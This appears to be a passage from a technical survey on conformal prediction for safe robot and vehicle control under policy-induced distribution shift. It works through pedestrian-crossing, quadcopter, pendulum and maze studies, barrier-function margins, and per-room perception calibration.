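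The trouble is its size. The simulated crossing that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use is simple enough to work it out, reading the units as metres and seconds. An encounter has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car's control is its velocity, so L_Xx = 1, L_Xu = 0.1 and A_T = 5, which just means that a velocity change of 1 m/s over five seconds moves the car by up to 5 metres. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves directly away from the car, at an extra speed of 1/(s² + 1) m/s when the car is s metres away. While the two stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the required clearance, L_Yx is about 0.076 and L_Yy about 1.076. (At smaller distances the constants grow without limit, because the push changes direction abruptly when the pedestrian passes from one side of the car to the other.)

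With these values, β_T is about 190. If the new plan changes the car's velocity by 1 centimetre per second, the formula gives a margin of 1.9 metres, although the car ends up at most 5 centimetres from where it would have been. The margin is this large mostly because of the factor 1.076, which multiplies a gap by almost 40 when compounded over fifty steps.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β_T grows exponentially with the horizon and can be far too conservative even for moderate T. As a practical alternative, they suggest estimating β_T by running the policies for a grid of radii, comparing the resulting controls and pedestrian paths, and taking the steepest slope found. They cite a result that, under mild assumptions about the data, such estimates are true upper bounds with confidence 1 − δ_β. The confidence in the safety claim then drops from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β.

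That loss is small in theory, but the grid has to include small radii, so somebody must run those policies before anyone has shown them to be safe. The margin was supposed to avoid this. Estimating the slope also requires observing the same pedestrian under two policies. A simulator can do this by replaying a pedestrian with the same intentions and chance events, but on a real street, two pedestrians differ for many reasons besides the car. The estimate therefore describes how simulated pedestrians react.

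Pedestrians also make decisions, which is probably a deeper problem than the size of β_T. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the gap in traffic is at least three seconds and waits otherwise. When the gap is close to three seconds, an arbitrarily small change in the car's speed can change the pedestrian's path by several metres, so no finite Lipschitz constant bounds the pedestrian's response. Yet people who wait instead of crossing are the standard example of the shift that the method is meant to handle.

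A weaker guarantee may still hold. If at most a fraction p of pedestrians change their minds and the bound holds for everyone else, coverage is at least 1 − α − p. A small policy change should change few decisions, so p may be small. But engineers would have to bound p separately, and the Lipschitz constants don't help with that.

### A radius that depends on itself

Let q be the threshold calibrated under the current policy π. The next radius r′ has to cover q plus the margin for the policy change:

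r′ ≥ q + β_T‖π(r′) − π‖.

The condition is circular because its right-hand side contains the new plan π(r′), which the planner can't compute until it knows r′. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve it in two ways.

One way to choose the new radius r′ is to search. Starting at q, the algorithm tries increasing radii, solves the planning problem for each, and measures how far the controls have moved from the current ones. Once a radius satisfies the condition, bisection narrows it down. A solution always exists if q is at most the current radius r, because r′ = r leaves the policy unchanged and needs no margin, but there may be none if q exceeds r. The search can handle a planner that suddenly switches from passing on the left to passing on the right, because such a large policy change produces a large margin, but it has to solve the planning problem again for every radius it tries.

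The other way is a formula. Assume that the planner itself is Lipschitz, so that ‖π(r′) − π(r)‖ ≤ L_U|r′ − r|, and set κ = β_T·L_U, which is then a closed-loop gain. It suffices that

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q ≤ r, the radius can shrink. Then |r′ − r| = r − r′, and the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

If q > r, the radius has to grow. Then |r′ − r| = r′ − r, and for κ < 1 the smallest solution is

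r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.25, a current radius of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.8, the new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04. The radius falls by 0.96, which requires a margin of 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. If the current radius is instead 1.0 and the threshold is 1.2, the new radius is (1.2 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 1.27. It must exceed 1.2 because increasing the radius also changes the policy, and that change needs its own margin.

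When the radius shrinks, this update is the same as Binny and Dixit's smoothing with γ = 1/(1 + κ), or 0.8 in this example. When the radius grows, the weight on q becomes 1/(1 − κ), which is more than 1. The new rule therefore slows only decreases in the radius, which avoids the undersized radii that smoothing produces when the requirement is rising.

The proof that L_U exists assumes a convex planning problem with a unique, well-behaved solution. Keeping clear of a pedestrian is not a convex constraint, so the proof doesn't cover the car study.

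L_U also can't be very small. If the route touches the tube's safety limit at some moment, widening the tube by 1 metre means the car's position at that moment must change by at least 1 metre. In the simulated crossing, A_T is 5, so this takes a velocity change of at least 0.2 m/s. L_U is therefore at least 0.2, and with β_T at 190, κ is at least 38. Even without any compounding (L_Yy = 1), κ would be at least 3.8.

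When κ = 38, the growth formula cannot be used. With a threshold of 0.8, the shrinking formula reduces a radius of 2.0 metres to about 1.97, or by 3 centimetres per episode. The simulated car reached its final radius within about three updates, so its κ must have been far smaller than the formula for β_T implies.

### The guarantee for each episode

An episode is one round of the recalibration loop. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the episode's calibration data, the next tube contains the pedestrian's path with probability at least 1 − α. With that confidence, the new radius is valid before anyone runs the new policy, and the composite claim follows if the planner finds a route that avoids the tube. Unlike Binny and Dixit's guarantee, this one doesn't require the radii to converge.

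With α = 0.1, as in both of the paper's experiments, the guarantee allows 100 clearance violations in an episode of 1,000 runs. That many violations would be intolerable on a street, though they don't matter in a simulator.

The confidence level applies to each episode separately. Each calibration succeeds with probability at least 0.95, whatever happened before, so the chance that 20 in a row succeed is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Setting δ = 0.0025 per episode raises that guarantee to 95%. With 1,000 runs, this only moves the threshold from the 940th smallest score to the 956th. With 200 runs, the Hoeffding correction for δ = 0.0025 is larger than α, so the engineers would have to use the exact binomial rank instead.

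No data supports the first radius r₀, so the method assumes that it is safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest picking one large enough for any policy the car might follow, but at a real crossing, a tube that wide may leave the planner without any route. A bad r₀ endangers the pedestrians in the first episode but doesn't invalidate later calibrations, because each uses data recorded under the policy that the car actually ran. The assumption matters more in Cherenson and Panagou's version, where r₀ has to stay safe throughout because the robots return to it whenever no new radius satisfies the condition.

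Convergence determines how much caution the car can eventually drop. A smaller tube rules out fewer routes, so the cost of the best plan never rises as the radius shrinks. If κ is below 1/3, then apart from calibration error, the distance between the radius and the fixed point r* is multiplied by at most 2κ/(1 − κ) each episode. If that error never exceeds C, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*. For κ = 0.25, the factor is 2/3 and the final distance is at most 4C.

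The limit of 1/3 on κ seems stricter than necessary, because with exact calibration the rule converges for any κ below 1. The limit comes from the case where the radius grows, and the proof applies that case's factor to every episode. When the radius shrinks, the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. If the calibration is exact, a radius that starts above r* never falls below it, because the rule allows for the requirement rising at rate κ as the radius shrinks. A radius that starts below r* jumps to r* or above in one episode and shrinks from then on.

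In the toy loop T(r) = 0.9 − 0.5r, plain recalibration alternated around 0.6, and every second radius was too small. With the margin, using κ = 0.5 and a start at 1.5, the threshold is 0.15 and the next radius is (0.15 + 0.75)/1.5 = 0.6. The rule reaches the fixed point in one step because the requirement rises as fast as κ allows. If the requirement rose more slowly, the radius would approach the fixed point from above over several episodes, and every radius would be valid.

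### Twenty episodes at the simulated crossing

In the car study, the predictor assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking straight ahead. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately left out the pedestrian's reaction to the car, so any reaction counts as prediction error. They ran 1,000 rollouts per episode with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, started from the largest permitted radius, and compared five rules.

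| Rule | Calibration data | Margin for policy change | Final radius | Tube coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | new in every episode | yes | about 0.78 | stays at the 90% target |
| Closed form | new in every episode | yes | about 0.78 | stays at the 90% target |
| Recalibration only | new in every episode | no | settles | near zero in early episodes, then recovers |
| One calibration | first episode only | yes | about 0.54 | falls to near zero |
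| Non-interactive calibration | pedestrians who don't react | no | about 0.54 | near zero |

Recalibration without a margin fails because shrinking the tube's radius increases the radius needed to cover the pedestrian's path. While the car keeps far away, it hardly disturbs the pedestrian, and calibration gives a threshold of about 0.54. If the car immediately adopts that threshold as its radius, it passes closer and pushes the pedestrian further off the predicted line, so the true path leaves the tube almost every time. The next calibration restores coverage, but only after the car has driven a whole episode with an invalid tube.

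The collapse is so complete partly because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical. They all react to the same car route by the same formula, and random variation spreads their positions by only about 11 centimetres in each direction by the end of a run. Their scores are therefore close together, and a shift of a quarter of a metre can move almost all of them past the threshold. In this case, Gendler and colleagues' lower bound on coverage falls to zero. In a real crowd, some people would swerve more than others, so coverage would probably fall more gradually.

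The rule that calibrates once fails even though it adds a margin, because it measures the margin from the current radius while its data come from the first one. As the radius settles, the policy changes become smaller and the margin shrinks to zero. The car ends up with a radius of 0.54, which the first episode's data never justified for the way it then drives. A margin covers only one step away from the policy that produced the data, so each further step needs new data.

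Most of the paths that leave the tube probably leave it on the safe side, because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, so they need not have led to collisions. The study is good evidence that the coverage guarantee breaks without the margin, but much weaker evidence about collisions. A pedestrian who sometimes steps towards the car's path would have been a harder test.

The radii after three updates also raise doubts about the value of κ. If κ is a true bound, the closed form should give the larger, more cautious radius, because it replaces the measured policy change with an upper limit. But the search gave the larger radius, about 0.80 against 0.78. Sampling noise may explain some of the difference, but the κ in the closed form may also have been a little too small.

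A better predictor would remove much of the problem. Wang and colleagues (2026) make the pedestrian's predicted path depend on the car's planned controls, and use robust conformal prediction to cover the shift that remains. If the prediction already includes the swerve, the error changes less when the plan changes. But this alone doesn't prove that a smaller margin is enough. The predicted path now changes with the policy too, and a crude bound would add that change to the change in the pedestrian's actual path. To justify a smaller margin, engineers would need to bound the difference between the actual and predicted reactions.

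### Six quadcopters

The second experiment uses QuadSwarm, a simulator for small quadcopter drones. One drone flies to a goal among five others. A learned policy steers it towards the goal without using any information about the others, and a filter based on a control barrier function changes each command as little as possible while keeping the drone out of their tubes. Each episode has 200 rollouts for calibration and another 100 for testing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used only the closed form here, because the search would have required running the planner many times per episode.

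The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one episode and to 1.02 after five, while the reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Tube coverage stayed above 90%. There were no collisions under this rule or any of the others.

They attribute this to the neighbours' training. The neighbours learned to fly together in a swarm where everyone avoids collisions, so they already expect others to keep their distance and barely change their behaviour when the tube shrinks. The numbers support this. Given the update rule, a first radius of 8, a second of 3.82 and κ = 0.6 imply a first threshold of about 1.31 metres. The threshold then fell to about 1 metre while the radius fell by 7, an average slope of roughly 0.04. There was almost no feedback to guard against, so the experiment barely tests whether the margin is necessary. It does show that the margin doesn't slow the shrinking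 much, since the radius got close to its final value within five episodes.

The rule without a margin reportedly earned a lower reward because it ended with a larger radius. This is puzzling because both rules can settle only where the radius equals the calibrated threshold, so they should reach the same radius. The difference may be due to noise, since with 200 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the second-largest score, which varies a lot between samples.

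The experiment uses κ = 0.6, so the convergence theorem, which requires κ < 1/3, doesn't cover it. The steady decline is still expected, because the factor for a shrinking radius is at most 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75. The more serious issue is that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the value 0.6 without deriving it. κ doesn't have to be small for the safety guarantee in each episode to hold, but it must be a true upper bound.

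The sensitivity bound also compares two fixed lists of controls, whereas the filter computes each control from the quadcopter's current position. This mismatch matters less in the equations as written, because the filter avoids the neighbours' predicted positions rather than their observed ones, and the quadcopter's own motion has no noise. From a given starting point, it therefore flies the same sequence every time. This no longer holds if a gust displaces the quadcopter or if the filter uses live observations, as a practical one would. The quadcopter's controls and the neighbours' movements then affect each other, and the bound would need a new derivation that accounts for how differences in one change differences in the other.

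Finally, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute a threshold for each of the five neighbours and use the largest as the single radius, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". The largest threshold covers each neighbour with probability at least 90%, but it may not cover all five at once with that probability. If their errors are independent and equally distributed, the chance that all five stay inside can be as low as 0.9⁵, or 59%. Without those assumptions, it can be as low as 50%. Similarly, five thresholds that each hold with 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 75% confidence.

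The measured coverage was better than that because the thresholds were so conservative. The second-largest of 200 scores covers a single neighbour about 99% of the time on average, so all five together are covered at least 95% of the time. With more rollouts, the thresholds would move closer to the 90% level and this unintended extra coverage would disappear.

Cherenson and Panagou avoid the problem by giving each run a single score. With 200 runs of five neighbours each, calibrating on the largest error in each run would cover all five neighbours together, however strongly their errors depend on one another. Their method also lets the designer tolerate a fixed number of misses per run, for example by using the second-largest error instead of the largest. Either way, the sample size is the number of runs, so there are 200 data points, not 1,000.

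## A controller with a learned model of its own dynamics

When a controller relies on a learned model of its own vehicle, its actions can shift the data even without pedestrians or neighbouring drones, because the margin it allows for model error affects where the vehicle goes and how hard it steers.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Let x be the state of a system, such as its position and speed, and let u be the control input. The true dynamics are ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of x.

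A control barrier function h(x) is nonnegative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses the example of a car following another at distance z and speed v. The car is safe if the gap is at least the distance it covers in one second, so h = z − v·(1 second).

To keep h from going negative, the controller chooses inputs that satisfy

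ḣ ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all. The inequality makes e^{γt}h nondecreasing, because its derivative is e^{γt}(ḣ + γh). Hence h(t) ≥ e^{−γt}h(0), and a system that starts safe stays safe.

The chain rule gives ḣ = ∇h·f(x, u), where the gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each state variable. At every moment, the controller picks whichever input satisfying the inequality is closest to the one it would otherwise have used. If the model is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

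A control Lyapunov function V(x) plays the same role for stability. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and the controller enforces V̇ ≤ −cV. V then shrinks at least as fast as e^{−ct}, which drives the state to the target.

Both conditions contain f, which the engineers don't know. They have a model f̂ with an error ε = f − f̂. In the worst case, the error points directly against the gradient and lowers ḣ by ‖∇h‖·‖ε‖. The robust barrier condition therefore demands

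∇h·f̂(x, u) + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖·r.

The robust Lyapunov condition is ∇V·f̂(x, u) + cV ≤ −‖∇V‖·r. If this holds and the model error is at most r, the true system satisfies the original condition.

For the following car, Hsu and Tsukamoto use γ = 2 and r = 0.102. The gradient has length √2, so according to the model, the closest the car can come to the boundary in the long run is h = √2 × 0.102/2, or about 7 centimetres, which is the only extra margin that robustness requires in this example.

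*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) describes such a compensation term as a common way to handle model uncertainty, and *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (2020) combines the robust barrier and Lyapunov conditions in a single quadratic program. The 2020 paper assumes a bound on the uncertainty, but finding that bound is the hard part when the model is learned from data.

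### Setting r by calibration

Hsu and Tsukamoto get r from conformal prediction and call the result conformal robustness. The score of a run is the largest model error along it,

s = sup ‖ε(x(t), u(t))‖ over all times t from 0 to T.

The paper sets r to the conformal threshold of the recorded scores and uses it in the robust conditions. If the new run's score is at most r, the condition on ḣ holds throughout the run. The paper therefore claims that the system stays safe up to time T with probability at least 1 − α, and it makes a matching claim for stability.

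The experiments covered four simulated systems: an inverted pendulum (calibrated radius 0.196), the car-following system (0.102), a car steering around an obstacle at constant speed (0.554), and a cart balancing a pole (0.144). In each case, the controller with the margin met its safety or stability condition, and the same kind of controller without the margin did not. The comparisons used 30 runs for each of the first two systems and 100 for the cart. They are good evidence that ignoring model error is a mistake, but the results don't include how often the model error in the test runs stayed below r.

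The guarantee requires the new run's score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, and Hsu and Tsukamoto state this as an assumption. They allow different runs to use different inputs. They also suggest weighting the data if the assumption fails, which reduces coverage somewhat.

The exchangeability assumption conflicts with how the controller is built. The controller in the new run depends on r, which is computed from all the calibration scores, but no calibration run depends on the new run. If the policy affects the errors, swapping the new run with a calibration run will generally change the joint distribution, whereas exchangeability requires it to stay the same.

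*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) relies on a similar assumption for a controller that plans with a learned model of images. It calibrates on the expert demonstrations used to train the model, and argues that exchangeability holds because these resemble the transitions encountered in planning. Resemblance isn't enough by itself. Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, so the argument needs an estimate of that distance. (If the calibration examples are themselves training examples, their errors will probably also be smaller than the errors on new data.)

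*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman, Matni and Lindemann, identifies the part of the certificate that still holds. Suppose the engineers fix a policy π, record runs under it, and compute the threshold r from those runs. If π happens to satisfy the robust barrier condition with that r, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is the one above, and exchangeability holds because π produces all the runs.

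A designer normally builds π by solving the quadratic program that includes r, but r isn't available until π has run. The certificate still justifies the freeze-and-check procedure described earlier.

Hsu and Tsukamoto come close to doing this. A neural network trained to act as a barrier function usually violates the robust condition slightly in some states, so they also calibrate the size of the violation, using a second set of runs collected under the controller built from the first threshold. The same runs could supply model errors under the right policy. Computing a second threshold from those errors and checking that it is no larger than r would replace the doubtful assumption with a test.

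### A margin that pushes the system out

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which calibration on safe runs produces an unsafe controller. The state is a single number, and the safe set is x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. The model is ẋ = u. In truth,

ẋ = −(1 + x)u,

so the control works backwards. The model error is ε = −(2 + x)u. Each run starts at a point x₀ drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the calibration policy always applies the input −u₀, where u₀ is positive.

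Under that input, ẋ = (1 + x)u₀, which gives x(t) = (1 + x₀)e^{u₀t} − 1. The state only grows, so every calibration run is safe. The error also grows, and its largest value comes at the end of the run:

s = u₀(2 + x(T)) = u₀(1 + (1 + x₀)e^{u₀T}).

The score increases with x₀, so the score of a run that starts at 1 − α is the (1 − α)-quantile:

r = u₀(1 + (2 − α)e^{u₀T}).

This is the radius that calibration would give with unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part in what follows.

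Now build the controller. The gradient of h is 1, and the robust barrier condition is u + γx ≥ r. The controller would prefer to keep applying −u₀, so it chooses the larger of −u₀ and r − γx. If r exceeds γ, the second value is larger everywhere in [0, 1], and the controller applies

u = r − γx.

According to the model, this input pushes x up and away from the boundary, but the true derivative, ẋ = −(1 + x)(r − γx), is negative, so x moves down towards it. At x = 0 the input is r and the model error is 2r, twice the error the controller allows for.

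The paper's appendix proves that if γ is below r/2, the model error exceeds r in every run. If T(r − γ) is also at least 1, every run leaves the safe set. The paper illustrates this with u₀ = 0.3, T = 2, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which give r ≈ 1.34.

The failure doesn't need such large inputs. The following numbers are a separate calculation from the same formulas and do not appear in the paper. With u₀ = 0.1, T = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the radius is 0.1 × (1 + 1.9 × 1.105), or about 0.31. The time it takes a run to fall from x₀ to zero is

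∫₀^{x₀} dx / ((1 + x)(r − γx)) = ln[(1 + x₀)r / (r − γx₀)] / (r + γ).

Setting this equal to 1 gives x₀ ≈ 0.32. So about 32% of runs leave the safe set within the horizon, although the certificate allows only 10%.

Coverage is even worse, at zero, because the error at the start of a run is above 0.31 for every x₀. That error is (2 + x₀)(r − γx₀), which falls from 0.62 at x₀ = 0 to 0.33 at x₀ = 1. The paper's condition that γ be below r/2 fails here, but that condition is only sufficient, not necessary. The other 68% of runs are still inside only because they end at T = 1, and all of them would have left by 3.4 seconds.

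A larger margin doesn't help, because the controller then applies a larger input, which increases the error. At x = 0, the error is 2r for every radius r, so no radius is valid with these numbers.

An engineer would notice reversed steering in the first test, but a milder model error shows when the loop is harmless. Suppose the true system is ẋ = (1 − g)u − d, so the model overestimates the control's effect by gu and misses a constant drift d. At the boundary the controller applies u = r, and the error is gr + d. The margin is large enough if r ≥ gr + d, which for g < 1 means r ≥ d/(1 − g). With g = 0.2, the controller needs a margin of 1.25d, whereas a calibration that barely used the control would have suggested d. A valid margin exists unless g is at least 1, when the control does nothing or works backwards. In the counterexample, g is 2 at the boundary.

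So for this kind of controller, the closed-loop gain measures how wrong the model is about the effect of the controls. Data from a single constant input, as in the counterexample, contain almost no information about this error.

### Bounding the growth of the score

As with the pedestrian crossing, the fix is to add a margin for the next policy change, but here the margin has to cover growth in the model error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the true dynamics as deterministic, so only the starting state is random. They compare two runs from the same starting state, one under policy π and the other under policy π′. Let d = ‖π′ − π‖ be the largest difference between the inputs the two policies choose in the same state, over all states the system can reach.

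The policies are now feedback rules, which choose u from the current state. The bound therefore has to account for the way a gap between the two trajectories changes the inputs, which then changes the gap. Let L_x and L_u be Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics with respect to state and input, and L_π that of the policy with respect to the state. The gap D between the trajectories grows at a rate of at most

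ΛD + L_u·d, with Λ = L_x + L_u·L_π.

Since D starts at zero, it is at most (L_u/Λ)(e^{ΛT} − 1)·d at time T. The model error has Lipschitz constants of its own, L_εx and L_εu. It changes because the states differ and because the inputs differ, and adding the two effects gives

|s(x₀, π′) − s(x₀, π)| ≤ β_T·d,

β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu·L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^{ΛT} − 1).

The first term is the immediate effect of a different input in the same state. The rest comes from trajectories drifting apart.

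The product β_T‖π′ − π‖ is the shift budget. As at the crossing, the next radius must be at least the calibrated threshold q plus this budget. The designer finds this radius by search or with the closed formulas, where κ = β_T·L_U.

In the counterexample, a designer with a correct budget β_T would find no valid next radius. A run from x₀ = 0 has a score of 0.21 under the calibration policy and at least 2r′ under the new one, so β_T is at least 2r′ − 0.21. The next radius would have to satisfy r′ ≥ 0.31 + 2r′ − 0.21, which is impossible for any nonnegative r′. But β_T depends on the true dynamics, and the designer could not have determined it from the calibration runs, which used a single constant input.

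If the radius satisfies the inequality, the guarantee for the next episode is the same as at the crossing, except that it covers staying in the safe set. The guarantee also requires that the runs start in the safe set, that the safe set be compact (closed and bounded), and that the policy be continuous. The robust barrier condition must also have a solution at the new radius in every relevant state, which calibration cannot establish. The stability theorem has the same form, with a Lyapunov function and a region around the target in place of the safe set.

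The convergence proof again requires κ below 1/3, and even then the radius only gets close to its fixed point. The radius reaches it exactly only if the number of calibration runs per episode grows without limit, because calibrating at a stricter level to gain confidence 1 − δ leaves a bias in any finite sample.

### A pendulum, a maze and a quadcopter

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the closed-form update on three simulated systems, all with α = 0.1. They compared it with recalibrating in each episode without a margin, with calibrating once, and with using r = 0. They tabulated results from the last episode for two of the systems.

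| System | Rule | Final r | Coverage | Safe or stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 10 episodes, 200 calibration and 100 test runs in each | r = 0 | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| | One calibration | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| | Recalibration only | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| | With shift budget | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, 20 episodes, 200 calibration and 500 test runs in each | r = 0 | 0 | – | 26.2% |
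| | One calibration | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| | Recalibration only | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| | With shift budget | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The pendulum comes from Hsu and Tsukamoto, but the model here is cruder, using polynomials of degree three instead of five. The controller's actions have practically no effect on the threshold in this experiment. If the threshold stayed at 0.5271 whatever the controller did, then with κ = 0.8 and a first radius of 2, nine updates would bring the radius to 0.528, as they did. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of the update rule, but a single calibration did just as well.

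The pendulum experiment also reveals a problem with the stability theorem that is unrelated to distribution shift. For certain combinations of angle and speed, the motor's torque has no immediate effect on V, so V has to be falling fast enough on its own. Near the upright position, V falls in proportion to the square of the angle, while the robust condition requires a margin proportional to the angle itself. For small angles the margin is larger, and no torque satisfies the condition. A rough calculation with the paper's V and r = 0.528 suggests that this problem extends to about one radian from upright. The theorem assumes that a suitable input exists in every state, so it doesn't cover this experiment, and the 100% stability is purely an empirical result. Hsu and Tsukamoto's version has the same problem, but with r = 0.196 and a different V, it extends only to about 0.16 radians.

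In the maze, a point robot moves among 17 circular obstacles towards a goal. The model is ẋ = u, but near each obstacle an unmodelled disturbance rotates the commanded velocity by 10 to 32 degrees. Here the policy does change the errors. At the first radius, about 2.75, calibration gave a threshold of 2.246. When the robot then used that threshold without recalibrating, its errors stayed below it in only two thirds of runs.

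All three calibrated rules still kept every run safe. The robust condition guards against an error that points straight at the obstacle, whereas rotating the velocity mostly pushes the robot sideways. The maze is therefore decent evidence that the budget protects coverage, but it shows only that some margin prevents collisions much better than none.

The scores are also so close together that the radii for 67% and 99.8% coverage differ by only 6%. In this maze, an engineer could have made up the missing coverage with a slightly larger safety factor.

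Of the three studies, only the maze has a κ (0.3) that satisfies the convergence condition. The paper doesn't derive this value, and it cannot have come from the formula for β_T. Away from the obstacles, the robot heads for the goal with u = 0.6 × (goal − x), so L_π is at least 0.6, and L_u is about 1. Over 12 seconds, this makes the bound on the gap between trajectories at least 2,200 times the difference between the policies. If the policies differ by 1 centimetre per second, the bound is at least 22 metres. The true gap in open space is less than 2 centimetres, because both trajectories head for the same goal and get closer together. A Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the policy reacts to the state but not in which direction, so stabilizing feedback increases the bound just as destabilizing feedback would.

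The reported radii allow a rough check of κ. The required radius was 2.246 when the robot used 2.75 and about 2.38 when it used 2.38, which gives a slope of about −0.36, slightly steeper than κ = 0.3 allows. Both required radii come from the extreme scores of 200 runs, so sampling noise could explain the difference, but 0.3 doesn't look like a safe upper bound.

The third system is a quadcopter that must fly through a corridor between fixed columns, each 2 metres in radius. Each of the ten episodes had 300 calibration runs and 200 test runs, with κ = 0.6. At the initial conformal radius of 2, the quadcopter tried to go around the whole obstacle field. Calibrating once reduced the radius to 0.671, and the quadcopter entered the corridor but got stuck. Repeated updates reduced the radius further, until the quadcopter consistently flew through while keeping the required distance.

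The feedback here has the opposite sign from that in the maze. A quadcopter with a large margin r keeps braking hard, and the model, which ignores damping, predicts hard braking poorly, so the model's errors rise and fall with r. Calibrating once was safe but too cautious to be useful, and updating the calibration let the quadcopter complete its task.

The safety theorem doesn't directly apply to the quadcopter. The theorem uses the first derivative of h, but each motor's thrust affects the distance to a column only through the fourth derivative of that distance. The controller therefore enforces a fourth-order condition, and a guarantee would need a separate argument about how model error affects that condition.

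### What the repair needs in practice

The budget requires a policy that changes smoothly with the state and with r. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive this from standard conditions on the quadratic program, one of which rules out any state where a constraint is exactly tight but has no influence on the solution. A safety filter that intervenes in some states but not others must pass through such states in between. The conclusion can still hold, as in the counterexample, where the larger of −u₀ and r − γx never changes by more than r does. But the proof as written covers only filters whose active constraints never change. A more serious obstacle is a control that loses its effect on h or V in some states, as the pendulum's torque does, because the required input can become arbitrarily large near those states.

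There is again no data to support the first policy, but here the paper allows that policy to be unsafe, as long as its runs last the full time T. In the maze, the first radius was calibrated on runs of the controller with r = 0, which collided in 74% of them. Such collisions are acceptable in a simulator. Starting with a large radius instead may leave the controller with no solution, as at the crossing, and in a system like the quadcopter it also causes larger errors.

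The score is harder to measure here than at the crossing, where one can compare the predicted and observed positions. The model error is the difference between the true and predicted rates of change of the state, and no sensor measures the full rate of change directly. *Neural Barriers* (2026) gives two ways to handle this. One approximates the rate of change from the difference between successive states. The other assumes that the dynamics and trajectories are smooth and computes an interval that contains the true error, which makes the controller more conservative.

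Computing speed and acceleration from differences between position readings amplifies sensor noise. If each reading is off by up to 1 millimetre and the sensor takes 100 readings per second, the speed computed from two successive readings can be off by 0.2 metres per second, a sizeable fraction of the radii in these studies. Acceleration computed from three successive readings can be off by 40 metres per second squared. Smoothing the data reduces the noise but can also flatten the brief peaks that determine the score. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume noise-free data and point to a separate conformal method for errors in the estimated state.

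Errors between two readings are a smaller problem. If the error changes at a rate of at most L, adding L times the sampling interval to the largest measured error gives an upper bound on the score. L again depends on the Lipschitz constants of the unknown dynamics.

Unlike in the pedestrian problem, the error ε(x, u) is a fixed function as long as the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, so a new policy causes only a covariate shift. The update rule does not use this advantage, because it reduces each run to its largest error and calibrates only on runs from the current policy. Older runs still contain valid measurements of the error at the states and inputs they visited, and a bound that holds separately for each state and input would remain valid when the policy changes.

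## Navigation and driving with errors calibrated for every state or region

Suppose a car's tubes contain the true paths of the people around it 99% of the time on open road and 60% of the time at crossings. If 10% of the calibration data come from crossings, overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%, just above a 95% target. Then the planner finds a faster route on which half of the states are crossings, and coverage drops to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%. This is a covariate shift: the mix of places has changed, but not the errors in any one place. (The total-variation bound allows for worse, a drop to 55.1%, because the two mixes differ by 0.4.)

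Engineers who know the new mix of places can weight the old data to match it. They don't need to know the mix if the radius is large enough in every kind of place. If one radius covers 95% of cases on open road and a larger one covers 95% at crossings, every route has at least 95% coverage, however often the planner changes the route. This requires enough data from each kind of place, and somebody has to decide which places count as the same kind.

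### One score for a whole room

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calibrate for the place in each room where perception errors are largest, instead of sorting places into kinds. Their four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, has to cross a room without hitting the furniture. A pretrained network called 3DETR uses the camera's depth measurements to draw boxes around the obstacles. The quality of the boxes depends on where the robot stands, which the planner decides, so a planner that relies on the boxes can lead the robot to viewpoints from which the network fails.

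The repair is to enlarge every box by the same amount on each side. For a room E and a robot state s, let u(s, E) be the smallest enlargement at which the boxes drawn from s contain every visible part of the obstacles. The score of the room is the largest such value over the set S of states the robot might occupy:

U(E) = max u(s, E) over all s in S.

A policy π visits only some of these states, so

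max u(s, E) over the states π visits ≤ U(E).

Only the left side depends on the policy. Each data point is now a whole room, so the scores are exchangeable if the calibration rooms and the new room are drawn independently from one distribution. Calibration gives a radius r with U(E) ≤ r in at least a fraction 1 − α of rooms. In each of those rooms, the boxes are right from all states at once, so they are right along any path, including one that the planner chooses after seeing the boxes. In terms of the loop map, T(r) cannot exceed the (1 − α)-quantile of U, whatever the planner does with r. The method therefore needs only one calibration and no Lipschitz constant.

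Mei and colleagues use the version of the guarantee that holds, with 99% confidence, for the calibration set actually used. With 400 rooms and α = 0.15, only about 11% of the calibration rooms may therefore have scores above r.

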